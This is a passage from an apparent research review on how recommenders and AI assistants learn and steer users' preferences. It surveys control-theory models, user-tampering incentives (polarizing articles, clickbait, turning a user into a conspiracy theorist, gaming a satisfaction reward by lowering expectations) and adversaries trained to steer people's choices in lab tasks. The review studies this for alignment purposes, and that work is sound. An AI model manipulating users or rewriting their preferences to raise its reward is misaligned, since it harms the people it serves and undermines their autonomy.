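The more a user with *confirmation bias* believes in an option, the more often they misperceive its failures. Biechy and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such a user has some chance of sticking with a worse option forever, because each misread failure strengthens the belief that causes the next one. In one simulation with four options, users began with a favourable view of the third-best option, which succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 80% for the best. Over 1,000 choices, biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones.

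The observer can detect this bias by making the user's favourite option fail repeatedly. Suppose the user's initial belief is equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, an estimated success rate of 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user's estimate falls to 5/22, or 23%, and the user usually switches to another option. A user who sees every failure as a success reaches an estimate of 21/22, or 95%, and keeps choosing the same option.

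When the observer made simulated users keep choosing an option and forced it to fail, 16 failures were enough to classify them with 95% accuracy. When users could choose freely and the option failed every time they picked it, the test took 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced only about 10 failures because they soon stopped picking it. The theorem guarantees success only after 260 rounds, so it is very conservative.

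The simulated bias was extreme. By the paper's formula, a user who is 83% confident notices only about 3 of every 10,000 failures. The free-choice test still worked, in 34 rounds, when users noticed about 8% of failures at first, but when they noticed about 11%, it did not reach the same reliability within 600 rounds. Biechy and colleagues had Qwen3-4B play the user, and it reported at most 35% of failures as successes, so it noticed at least 65%. A bias that small might be much harder to detect with this test, which nobody has run on people.

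Qwen3-4B did better as an observer once it could see the interventions. When the observer forced users to keep choosing the failing option, its yes-or-no answers eventually reached 68% accuracy. Its confidence scores were more informative, and at best ranked a biased user above an unbiased one 92% of the time.

Forced failures don't expose every bias. A user with a static bias who never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0) sees a forced failure just as an unbiased user does, so a system can't distinguish the two users with any schedule of forced failures. Forced successes should distinguish them, since a biased user with u = 0.9 would miss a tenth of the successes, but Biechy and colleagues don't analyse that case.

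When v is above zero, forced failures do break the tie. In the earlier example with v = 0.3, the biased user would see about five of the 16 forced failures as successes, and the estimate would fall to about 45% instead of 23%. Biechy and colleagues leave open how well interventions can identify such users in general, and whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Their impossibility theorem covers only static biases, and confirmation bias might leave a recognizable pattern in a user's choices.

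They do not recommend using the test on real users as it stands. Sixteen failures in a row would drive many people away, and they say fabricating results should be strictly prohibited. Instead, they suggest studies with consent, low stakes and real counter-evidence.

*Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (Cipresso, 2026) proposes a general framework for this kind of testing. An experimenter exposes a person to a series of controlled changes, such as switching the rules of a task in virtual reality, and fits a model to the responses. The model passes if it also reproduces the person's behaviour under changes that were not used to fit it. Cipresso calls a set of changes informative if any two different models would behave differently under at least one of them.

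Taken literally, this criterion is too strict for most models. If a parameter such as the push can take any value in a range, two models can be arbitrarily similar, so no set of changes separates every pair by a fixed margin. An experimenter would have to settle for separating models that differ by some minimum amount. The general idea is still useful for feeds. Clips matched to the user's interest don't distinguish the three users in the table at the start of this section, but a run of unrelated clips would.

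Even a perfect set of tests would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because all the explanations for eating Doritos predict the same behaviour in every situation. In Biechy and colleagues' model, forced failures can reveal a bias only because of the model's assumption that the user wants successes.

### Does this protect users?

To steer what somebody does, a system needs to learn only how the person's behaviour responds to its inputs, which engineers call the *input-output map*. To serve the person's real preferences, it also needs to learn why they behave that way. A pantry designed to maximize Doritos sales should order larger bags whichever row of the table is true. A pantry designed to help its owner should order larger bags if the owner simply loves Doritos, but smaller ones if the owner is trying to eat healthily.

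Economists have also found that data can sometimes determine how people would behave under new conditions without determining what they want (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). In other cases, two reward functions that fit today's behaviour may make different predictions in a new environment. A platform that can run experiments can try the new environment and measure what happens. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training language models on people's choices between replies can produce useful behaviour while leaving the underlying reward only partly identified.

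These limits give users some protection, because a system can't deliberately exploit an effect it can't identify. The logs from the feed that always matches the user's interest don't show whether its clips have any effect, so the system can't plan around that effect, and an outsider who has only the logs can't detect it either. But the platform can remove this limit by randomizing a few clips. By the previous section's estimate, a large platform would then need only minutes to detect the average push.

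Users have some protection when their preferences are hidden, but only against an operator who needs to know whether their wants have changed or just their habits. Few operators need to know this. For example, a shop that wants repeat purchases can measure them without knowing whether its customers' wants have changed.

Side effects can also occur in directions that no one can observe. In the earlier example, a feed that maximizes watch time makes the user dissatisfied with their tools whether or not anyone can measure the dissatisfaction. If no one can, designers who wanted to avoid this effect would have no signal that the feed was causing it.

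In the example with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the system sees a user who has settled on the second option. If the user is biased, the options actually succeed 80% and 50% of the time, and switching to the first would gain 0.3 successes per choice. If the user is unbiased, they succeed 40% and 55% of the time, and switching would lose 0.15. A system trying to help the user should therefore recommend switching only if the probability that the user is biased exceeds one third. Observing more of the user's choices never changes that probability. A system designed to maximize its commission on the second option doesn't need to know the probability, because it would recommend that option either way.

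Auditors face the same difficulty as well-meaning systems. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it pushes them into situations where they act badly by their own reward function. An auditor has to know that reward function to apply the definition. An auditor who can measure only behaviour can show that a feed changed what people do, but needs further assumptions to show that it made them worse off.

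So non-identifiability mostly hinders auditors and systems designed to help users, while giving users little protection from systems designed only to change their behaviour. Asking users what they want, or testing them with their consent, would reduce the problem, but the same information can help someone exploit them. For example, a test for confirmation bias identifies people who keep choosing a product after it has repeatedly failed them, and a dishonest seller could use the results to target them.

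## When does knowing the response make steering possible?

A feed's operator may know exactly how a user responds and still be unable to change the user much, because the clips' effects are too weak or fade too fast. A feed can also steer people when its operator knows very little about them.

### How far the clips can push

The most that clips can sustain in the toy model is a departure of 0.5 from the user's ordinary level, because at that point the strongest clip only just replaces the interest that fades at each step. More generally, if the memory is a, the push is b and inputs lie between −1 and 1, the reachable set for a user who starts at 0 runs from −R to R after N interactions, where

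R = b (1 − a^N) / (1 − a)

Raising the interest to 0.3 takes at least 46 of the strongest clips, and raising it to 0.45 takes 114. To hold the interest at 0.3, the operator must keep showing clips of strength 0.6. If the feed switches to unrelated clips, the interest fades at a rate determined by the memory.

Whether 0.5 is a lot depends on how much the interest moves by itself. The last column of this table shows how far it typically wanders if other things in the user's life shift it by about 0.02 per step, as in the earlier example of drift.

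| Memory | Push | Largest lasting change | After 50 strongest clips | After 50 unrelated clips | Wandering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The feed can steer the user in the top row strongly, holding the interest five times as far from normal as it usually wanders. In the second row, steering is negligible. The user in the third row responds to each clip as strongly as the one in the top row, but forgets so quickly that the pushes don't accumulate. In the bottom row, each push is a tenth as strong, and an experiment lasting one evening would probably miss the effect. But after 693 of the strongest clips, or two weeks of evenings, the interest would reach 0.5, and it would take another two weeks to fall halfway back.

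The reachable set has a different shape under other response rules. Under biased assimilation, the effect of a clip doesn't fade after the clips stop. But a user who is exactly indifferent to woodworking doesn't respond to woodworking clips, so a feed would first have to show something related that the user already likes.

### Is there enough time?

A target inside the reachable set is still out of reach in practice if the user changes or leaves too soon. A rough condition for steering one person is

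T_learn + T_settle < the smaller of T_drift and T_stay

Here T_learn is the time it takes to learn the response, T_settle is the time the user's state takes to get close to its new value, T_drift is the time until the learned response is badly out of date, and T_stay is how long the person keeps using the system.

In the toy model, the interest moves 95% of the way to its new value in 149 interactions. Learning takes between 124 and 3,330 interactions depending on the method, with random clips the slowest. At the drift rate assumed earlier, a tenth of its size in 20 days, the push changes by half in about 500 days. Suppose also that the person stays for 90 days.

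| System and method | Learning plus settling | Within 500 days? | Within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed, 50 clips a day, slow method | 70 days | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant, twice a day, slow method | 4.8 years | No | No |
| Assistant, decay rate known | 137 days | Yes | No |
| Assistant, response learned from other users | 75 days | Yes | Yes |

The condition is stricter than necessary, because a system can learn and steer at the same time. For example, showing a person a run of strong clips raises their interest and also reveals how much such clips increase it.

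The figures for the assistant depend heavily on the assumption that interests fade with each interaction rather than with each hour. If the time constant were instead one day, whatever the person does, somebody who watches 50 clips a day would still have a memory of 0.98 per clip. Somebody who consults an assistant twice a day would have a memory of only 0.61 per reply, so a push of 0.01 could sustain a change of no more than 0.025.

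Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for real users' preferences. The unknowns include the memory, the push of the strongest available item, how fast both drift, and whether forgetting depends on elapsed time or the number of interactions. Experiments have measured how particular inputs change people's choices, but those measurements don't give a time constant for their preferences. The condition therefore identifies what an auditor would have to measure, but we can't yet tell whether any platform meets it.

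### Steering without a full model

Feedback can replace most of the knowledge that identification would provide. Suppose a feed shows the strongest woodworking clip whenever the average of its last 20 readings of a user's interest is below 0.3, and an unrelated clip otherwise. The interest will eventually hover around 0.3 whether the user's push is 0.01 or 0.02, although nobody has estimated the push. The designer only has to know that the clips raise the interest. If the clips put the user off, each low reading would prompt another clip and drive the interest down toward −0.5.

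A constant broadcast shows everyone the same thing regardless of how they react, so it needs no measurements, but it is less precise. A steady clip strength of 0.6 brings the first of these users to 0.3 and the second to 0.6.

A broadcast can also backfire if people discount recommendations that are far from their own views. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, study a network of people with opinions between −1 and 1 and a recommender that tries to bring everyone to 1. If everybody starts with the same opinion x and gets the same recommendation u, their model becomes

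x(t+1) = a x(t) + (1 − a) u exp(−α (u − x(t))²)

where a is the weight on people's existing opinions and α is how quickly they lose interest in recommendations they disagree with. With α = 4, a recommendation of 0.5 eventually brings everyone to 0.5. Above a threshold of about 0.78, the outcome depends on where people start. A recommendation of 0.9 attracts people who start above about 0.55, but everyone below that ends up near 0.05. Somebody who starts at 0.3 moves away from the recommendation, and the milder message would have worked much better.

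This result depends heavily on how the model treats rejection. When the recommendation is very far from x, the exponential is nearly zero, so the equation moves the person's opinion toward 0 instead of leaving it unchanged. If a rejected recommendation had no effect, a strong broadcast would work slowly on people who disagree with it but wouldn't push them back.

Personal targeting avoids the problem by keeping each recommendation slightly ahead of the person's current opinion. With α = 4, the best recommendation is about 0.35 for a person whose opinion is 0, 0.53 for a person at 0.3 and 0.76 for a person at 0.6. Once a person reaches 0.875, the recommender can simply recommend 1. Grünter and colleagues prove that this policy brings everybody to 1 from any starting point, and that no other policy gets them closer in a given number of steps. Each recommendation depends only on that person's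 own opinion, so the recommender doesn't need to know who influences whom.

The policy doesn't need an exact value of α either, only a cautious upper limit on people's resistance. If α is between 3 and 10, a policy designed for 10 always succeeds, though more slowly than necessary when people are more receptive. A policy designed for 3 can fail because its recommendations may be too far ahead of people's current opinions. The policy does require an exact measurement of each person's current opinion, which no real feed has, and the proofs assume that α is the same for everyone.

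### When the user chooses from a menu

Most feeds offer several items and let the user pick, which limits what an operator can bring about. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, model a user who picks from each menu with probabilities proportional to the items' scores, which depend on the user's past choices. The "preferences" in this model are probabilities of choosing, so the results are about behaviour.

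For example, suppose there are ten topics, each menu offers two of them, and a topic's score is 0.1 plus 0.9 times its share of the user's past choices. If woodworking is on every menu, a user who has chosen all ten topics equally often will pick it half the time. The feed can't raise that rate immediately. But each choice of woodworking raises its score, and if the feed keeps pairing it with randomly chosen topics, its share of the user's choices eventually settles at about 89%.

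Learning such a user's scores can take an extremely long time if the user gives every past choice equal weight. After t choices, changing the user's overall mix by half takes about t/2 more, so each new mix the recommender tests multiplies the total number of choices by 1.5. Ten topics form 45 different half-and-half pairs. By Agarwal and Brown's lower bound, testing all 45 takes at least 56 million choices, or about 3,000 years at 50 a day, even if the recommender could force every choice and read the scores directly. Agarwal and Brown avoid this by assuming that the scores follow a rule simple enough to work out from tests near one mix.

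The obstacle disappears when users gradually forget their past choices. In *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2023), older choices count for less, and a discount factor of 0.98 means that roughly the last 50 matter. If the user's memory is long but still short compared with the whole interaction, the user's scores for items change slowly enough for the recommender to use a local approximation and update it with occasional tests. If scores also rise roughly in line with familiarity, the recommender can do nearly as well as almost any fixed mix of choices. A user with a short memory can be steered faster but is harder to model, and Agarwal and Brown prove that, for some smooth scoring rules, the recommender's losses then grow faster than any polynomial in the number of items.

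Brown, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden generalize this approach in *Online Stackelberg Optimization via Nonlinear Control* (2024). They call a system *locally controllable* if, from any state, some input keeps the state where it is and others move it a short distance in any direction. The definition allows this distance to shrink near the edge of the state space, as it does in the toy model, where the strongest clip can raise an interest of 0 by 0.01 but an interest of 0.4 by only 0.002.

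Local controllability lets a system head for a distant target in small steps. If the response is unknown, one algorithm makes a small test movement in each direction, fits a straight-line approximation to the response, takes a step and repeats. The approximation only has to be right near the user's current state. The algorithm's total shortfall from the best fixed state grows as the square root of the number of interactions, provided the response stays constant and the system starts with an input that keeps the user's state roughly unchanged.

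If an opponent can push the state even slightly harder than the system can push it back, no algorithm can guarantee success, even when the opponent's pushes are limited to a fixed total. By this standard, the toy user's random wandering of 0.02 per step is too large. But the wandering isn't chosen to oppose the feed, so steering the toy user is still feasible on average.

### Inputs that also probe

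For a linear system with ordinary noise, engineers can first estimate the state with a Kalman filter, then choose the input that would be best if the estimate were exactly right. This is the *separation principle*, which the optimal control model of pilots relies on. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the principle fails for bilinear observations, in which each reading depends on the input multiplied by the state.

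A small example shows why. Suppose a feed has two clips left to show, and the operator wants the user's interest to stay at 0. The best estimate of the interest is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The interest doesn't fade, a clip of strength u adds u to it, and the reading is u times the interest plus noise of 0.2. If the cost is the sum of the squared interests and squared clip strengths, the part that depends on the first clip is

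2.5 u² + 0.5 / (1 + 25 u²)

The first term is the cost of disturbing the user, and the second is the cost of remaining uncertain when choosing the next clip. The standard approach treats the estimate as exact and chooses u = 0, which reveals nothing and has a cost of 0.50. A clip of strength 0.22 in either direction lowers the cost to 0.35. Because u = 0 is a local maximum of the cost, any small change in u would lower it.

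Sattar and colleagues' 2026 tutorial on bilinear systems gives a case in which one input reveals the state but doesn't move it. An assistant's question about what the user likes would be similar. A controller built on the separation principle never uses such an input, because it adds to the total penalty the controller is meant to minimize and appears to achieve nothing. In simulations with six hidden variables, a method that plans for its own future uncertainty reduced this total by close to 40% compared with the standard approach. It used slightly stronger inputs, particularly when it was uncertain, and its estimates were more accurate. However, nobody has yet designed a controller with guaranteed stability for this kind of system.

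Since 1960, engineers have used the term *dual control* for using the same inputs to regulate a system and to learn how it responds. A system optimized over a long enough horizon would therefore tend to experiment on its users even if nobody had told it to. But if an operator separates learning from steering, the feed may settle into a routine and stop learning about the user.

### What the platform optimizes

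These results are all about models, and none of the theorems uses data from people. Platforms don't usually design their recommenders as controllers. Some recommenders use reinforcement learning, which optimizes long-run reward by trial and error, but De Pasquale and colleagues describe these as largely experimental. The models can still show what a platform's objective would lead to if a system pursued it effectively.

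Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, write such an objective for a network of users with opinions on several topics. It rewards recommendations that match users' opinions, as a stand-in for engagement. It penalizes extreme opinions, departures from where opinions would settle without the recommender, strong recommendations, and differences between what connected users see. For one user and one topic, with the opinion x measured from its natural level, the cost per unit of time is

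−e x u + (p + d) x² + r u²

where e is the weight on engagement, p and d are the penalties on extreme and altered opinions, and r is the penalty on strong recommendations. For a given x, the cheapest recommendation is u = e x / (2r). Substituting it leaves a cost of (p + d − e²/(4r)) x², so the condition for a well-behaved loop is

p + d > e² / (4r)

If engagement counts for more than this, a more extreme opinion lowers the platform's cost.

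With numbers from their examples, e = 6, r = 1, and the opinion follows dx/dt = −2x + u. The cost is then (u − 3x)² + (p + d − 9) x².

- **If p + d is 10**, the best policy recommends 0.59 times the user's current opinion, and the opinion returns to its natural level.
- **If it is 9**, the cost is zero whenever u = 3x. The best policy always recommends three times the user's opinion, which grows without limit.
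- **If it is 8**, the same policy earns the platform more the further the opinion runs away.

Mariano and Frasca say that in the last case, the cost has a finite lower limit that no policy reaches. This is true only if the opinion must eventually return to its natural level, since a slower return then always has a slightly lower cost. Without that requirement, the cost has no lower limit.

*Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) adds a penalty for recommendations that differ from the user's current opinion. In the example, a penalty weight of 1 lowers the threshold that p + d must exceed from 9 to 7, because the penalty discourages recommending three times the user's opinion. When the objective is well behaved, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*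 splits the design into choosing the best resting point for everyone's opinions and finding a feedback rule that leads there. Under the best such rule, each recommendation may have to depend on the opinions of everyone in the network.

Mariano and Frasca assume that the platform sees every opinion exactly and knows how opinions respond, but acknowledge that a real platform would have to estimate both. They also put no limit on how strong a recommendation can be. With limited inputs, a runaway opinion stops at the edge of the reachable set. If the toy feed follows the rule u = 3x, the interest grows by 1% per interaction. A user who starts at 0.01 reaches 0.33 after about 350 clips. At that point the rule selects the strongest clip available, and the interest then drifts up toward 0.5. A user who starts at −0.01 ends up near −0.5.

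## Why would a system steer preferences that nobody asked it to change?

In Mariano and Frasca's model, a platform that puts enough weight on engagement does best by pushing a user's opinion to an extreme. The incentive to change people doesn't depend on the details of the objective in that model. Suppose a platform trains its feed to maximize the total minutes a user watches. Those minutes depend on the user's tastes, which depend partly on earlier clips. Each clip therefore affects the total both directly and by influencing what the user will want to watch later. If changing the user's tastes would gain more minutes than it loses, the best plan will change them, even though the objective counts only minutes.

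For example, a feed has two clips left to show to someone who watches cooking clips for 3 minutes and woodworking clips for 1. Seeing one woodworking clip would get this person interested enough to watch a second woodworking clip for 6 minutes.

| Plan | First clip | Second clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, cooking | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooking, woodworking | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Woodworking, cooking | 1 | 3 | 4 |
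| Woodworking, woodworking | 1 | 6 | 7 |

A myopic optimizer, which counts only the immediate response, shows cooking both times. An optimizer that counts both clips shows woodworking first, even though the user currently likes it less. If later minutes count for a fraction γ of present ones, changing the user's taste yields a higher total when 1 + 6γ > 3 + 3γ, or γ > 2/3.

Changing a user's interest can also increase total minutes when the effect is weaker, if the session is long enough. If the new interest yielded only 4 minutes per clip, the system would lose 2 minutes at the start and gain 1 minute on every later clip, so it would come out ahead in any session of more than three clips. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for a user with two possible sets of preferences, where the system can cause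 a permanent switch from one to the other. If the average reward after the switch exceeds the best available without it, then over a long enough horizon every optimal policy causes the switch, because the loss from switching is fixed while the gain grows with every step. Users whose interests fade need repeated pushes, so for them the gain must also outweigh the losses from those pushes.

### Earlier versions of the argument

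*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system that predicts clicks. The system can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its users or by making them easier to predict. It might change what people click on, or drive away the people it predicts badly. The paper uses the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for an algorithm changing the distribution of its own inputs. The shift can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crash it predicted.

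A year later, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) applied a similar argument to the reinforcement learning systems that platforms had begun to adopt. Kasirzadeh and Evans drew the recommendation problem as a causal diagram and looked for paths from the system's choices to its reward. One path runs through the user's hidden interests, so the system could learn to increase its reward by changing those interests, which they call *user tampering*. By their definition, a system exploits this path if the same training, in a world where recommendations didn't affect users, would have led it to recommend something different in at least one situation.

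Other researchers had suggested treating preference steering as reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system that steers preferences changes the user and leaves that function the same. The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity has no effect on what the system observes, whereas a user's interests affect every click the system observes.

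They also ran a simulation in which a system recommends 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a ceiling of 75%. The system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side the user was on. It then spent the second quarter showing mostly articles from the opposing side, and the rest showing articles the user now agreed with more strongly. It didn't try to shift centrists, since it couldn't polarize them.

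This can increase total clicks. By a rough calculation, if eight opposing articles raised the strong-left user's click rate from 40% to 75%, the system would lose about 2.4 clicks on those eight and gain about 5.3 on the last 15. But in the simulation, a much simpler rule got about as many clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. About three of its ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so it would polarize users a little by accident.

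Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed the polarizing effect, basing it loosely on experiments with social media users, so their simulation shows what an algorithm would do with such an effect but doesn't measure how strong the effect is. They also use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably, though their simulation changes only the probability of a click, which could reflect any of the three.

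### Why myopia is not a guarantee

If looking ahead creates the incentive to steer preferences, a system that never looks ahead should be safe. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. A learner that considers only the immediate reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the learners almost never did.

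The result changed when the researchers used *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. A learner that always cooperates scores 0 per step, and one that never does scores −0.5. Selection therefore favours cooperators, even though each learner is still trained only on its immediate reward. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating.

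Even without selection, a standard myopic algorithm called Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. It usually repeated its last action, so when it cooperated, it tended to receive the point for having cooperated the step before, and it credited that point to the current action instead of the earlier one. This is weaker evidence, because it happened only under starting conditions the researchers had chosen to produce it.

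They then simulated a news recommender trained only to predict the next click. Some drift in users' interests was inevitable, because the simulated users always became more interested in whatever the recommender put at the top. Selecting the most accurate of 20 learners every ten steps made users' interests drift faster and further than training without selection, except at accuracies below 60%. The researchers also tried moving learners between groups of users, so that no learner would benefit from its own influence. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation, where the groups had grown too different from one another.

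A company could select for influence in the same way without noticing. Suppose it tests two myopic rankers on users like the one in the first example. One shows cooking clips, and users watch each for 3 minutes. The other overestimates the appeal of woodworking, so it shows woodworking clips, and users watch the first for 1 minute and each later one for 6. After a month the company keeps the second ranker because it got more watch time. If the company then retrains that ranker on recent data, its high estimate of woodworking's appeal will be correct, because these users now prefer woodworking.

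Some kinds of influence work immediately, so myopia does not discourage them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait. Suppose a misleading headline gets 5 minutes of viewing instead of 3 but leaves the user disillusioned, so that every later clip gets only 2. A myopic feed uses the headline at once. A feed that plans over two clips gets 7 minutes (5 + 2) by using it first and 8 (3 + 5) by saving it for second. If it makes a new plan after every clip, it will keep putting the headline off. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon also leaves time for slower kinds of influence to work, such as building a habit over weeks. The researchers conclude that no choice of horizon is sure to remove every incentive to influence people.

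### Whose preferences should count?

The usual model for such problems, a Markov decision process, has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩. S is the set of states of the outside world, Θ is the set of possible states of the person, and A is the set of actions the system can take. T gives the probability of the next s and θ, given the current s and θ and the action. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ.

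They define influence as any difference between how θ develops under the system and how it would develop if the system did nothing. This includes side effects as well as changes the system exploits. θ also includes beliefs and moods, so a system can influence it without changing preferences.

Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob as he is now values each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy content at −100. As a conspiracy theorist, he would value them at −100 and 100. Over three steps, the totals depend on which Bob does the judging:

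| Who judges | Never show conspiracies | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he starts | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he ends up | 30 | 300 |

A designer who assumes that preferences are fixed writes down a single reward function and doesn't choose between these rows. The row then depends on when the system collects data from Bob. A recommender that learns from live clicks uses the top row, so it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever the horizon is three steps or more. A system that learns Bob's preferences once, at the start, uses the middle row. Developers commonly train language models on ratings that people give afterwards, which resembles the bottom row. A system can therefore be rewarded for changing preferences even though its designer assumed they were fixed.

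Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of what an aligned system should maximize:

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Show conspiracies | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracies, even with only one step | Ignores all earlier objections |
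| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in the starting preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Do nothing | Can still lead to harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with a ban on influence | Do nothing | May rule out most useful actions |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | Do nothing | Allows clickbait and makes the system less capable |
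| Privileged reward | One version of the person, whom the designer picks | Depends on the version | Somebody has to pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person that could come about | Do nothing | May allow only inaction |

Several notions that protect Bob fail in other cases. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, a system that optimizes initial reward keeps him one, even if he later begins to change his mind. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Initial reward, natural shifts reward and myopic reward all favour pushing him into it.

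ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as the system doing nothing. Among those policies, it selects one for which no alternative is better for one version without being worse for another. Doing nothing always meets the first condition, and in Bob's case it is the only policy that does. They conclude that all eight notions either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical.

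The examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would fail in practice. One could also object to adding up scores from different versions of Bob. If the original Bob hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps he should score it at −1,000. That would only delay the problem, since showing conspiracies would still earn more total real-time reward from 13 steps onward. The original Bob could choose a larger penalty, but the conspiracy theorist Bob could also choose a larger reward.

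A more serious problem is that the numbers don't represent why a change is good or bad. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she starts, she is glad of the nudges. Her case has the same mathematical structure as Bob's, so a rule based only on that structure can't distinguish them. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A richer model could include the fact that one system encourages and the other misleads, but someone would have to decide which differences matter.

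### When is influence acceptable?

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should make that decision openly. It considers it implausible that an AI system could avoid influencing people's preferences, because people form them by interacting with tools, media and each other. Schools and public health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, often with wide approval. The paper therefore rejects ParetoUD as too conservative and proposes that systems support preferences that people endorse on reflection.

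They measure this endorsement by the person's preferences at the end of the interaction, which is a problem because Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what happened to him, just as he does under final reward. But their proposal has other safeguards. A system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate, which would protect Bob if the conspiracy theories are false. It must also keep the person's short-term wants and deeper values from conflicting too much, preserve their options when it is unsure what they want, and limit its overall influence. The proposal would rule out a feed that gives somebody a taste for gambling without telling them anything false only if the feed failed one of these last three tests.

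The limit on influence needs more work. Kanwal and Tran describe part of it as a limit on how fast preferences change, but their formula limits how far a person's preferences can be from where they would have been under some baseline. With a limit of 0.1 and inaction as the baseline, the toy feed from earlier sections would have to stop at an interest of 0.1, however slowly it got there. Another part of the limit adds up this distance over time, so even a small lasting change would eventually reach the limit, even if the person were glad of it. The choice of baseline is also unsettled. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing educational systems with a human tutor, and acknowledge that inaction is a poor baseline for somebody with an addiction.

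Some designers want systems to shape people's mental states deliberately. *Coadaptive Value Alignment* (Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that estimate a person's trust, expectations and comfort, and choose actions partly to improve them. For example, a robot might work more slowly for a while to win back a colleague's trust. The paper argues that robots affect people's trust whether or not anyone models this effect, and that designers must model it to limit it, for example by capping how fast trust may change.

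In a first test, students followed instructions to drive a Boston Dynamics Spot robot either competently or incompetently while others watched. Observers who didn't know the instructions rated the competent driving higher, with a correlation of 0.69. This shows that a robot's movements affect what people believe about its competence, but the study didn't test whether an agent could learn to manage those beliefs or whether people's preferences changed.

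Tsoi and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which they call "influential inseparability": an agent that can improve someone's mental state can use the same means to manipulate them. They leave safeguards to future work. Their objective makes the problem worse because it rewards satisfaction, which they say depends on how results compare with expectations. An agent could therefore score well by lowering expectations and then exceeding them. Shaping trust is easiest to justify when it brings trust closer to the robot's actual reliability, but a reward for satisfaction doesn't require that. A robot that slows down because it has detected a person nearby gives that person a good reason to trust it, but it could earn the same reward by slowing down only to look careful, without being any safer.

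## Have experiments steered people with models fitted to their behaviour?

Experimenters have steered people's choices in short laboratory tasks, both with models fitted to earlier participants and with hand-written rules. Steering people in daily life has proved harder. Control engineers have modelled individual people's walking with modest accuracy. In a large trial, phone notifications chosen by a learning algorithm raised step counts by about 4 to 5% compared with no notifications.

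### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) ran the most direct laboratory test, reported in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They first recorded people doing a task under ordinary conditions and fitted a recurrent neural network to the records. This kind of network updates a few internal numbers after every choice and uses them to predict the next one. They then froze the network and used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer it. Finally, they used the adversary on new people, whose choices replaced the network's. In two of the three tasks, the network followed each person's choices and gave the adversary a running estimate of the person's state, much as a Kalman filter does for a controller.

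The adversary has to practise on the network rather than on people because it learns slowly. The researchers trained some adversaries for up to a million iterations, more than any group of volunteers could supply.

In one task, people made 100 choices between two squares and earned a cent each time their choice revealed a smiling face. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 choices. People saw only the result for the square they picked. The researchers trained the adversary to make people pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

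In simulations, the adversary steered players by rewarding the target square several times in a row at the start, until the player settled on it, and then only now and then. Meanwhile, it used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square. If the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a few trials. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go straight back. With these players, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

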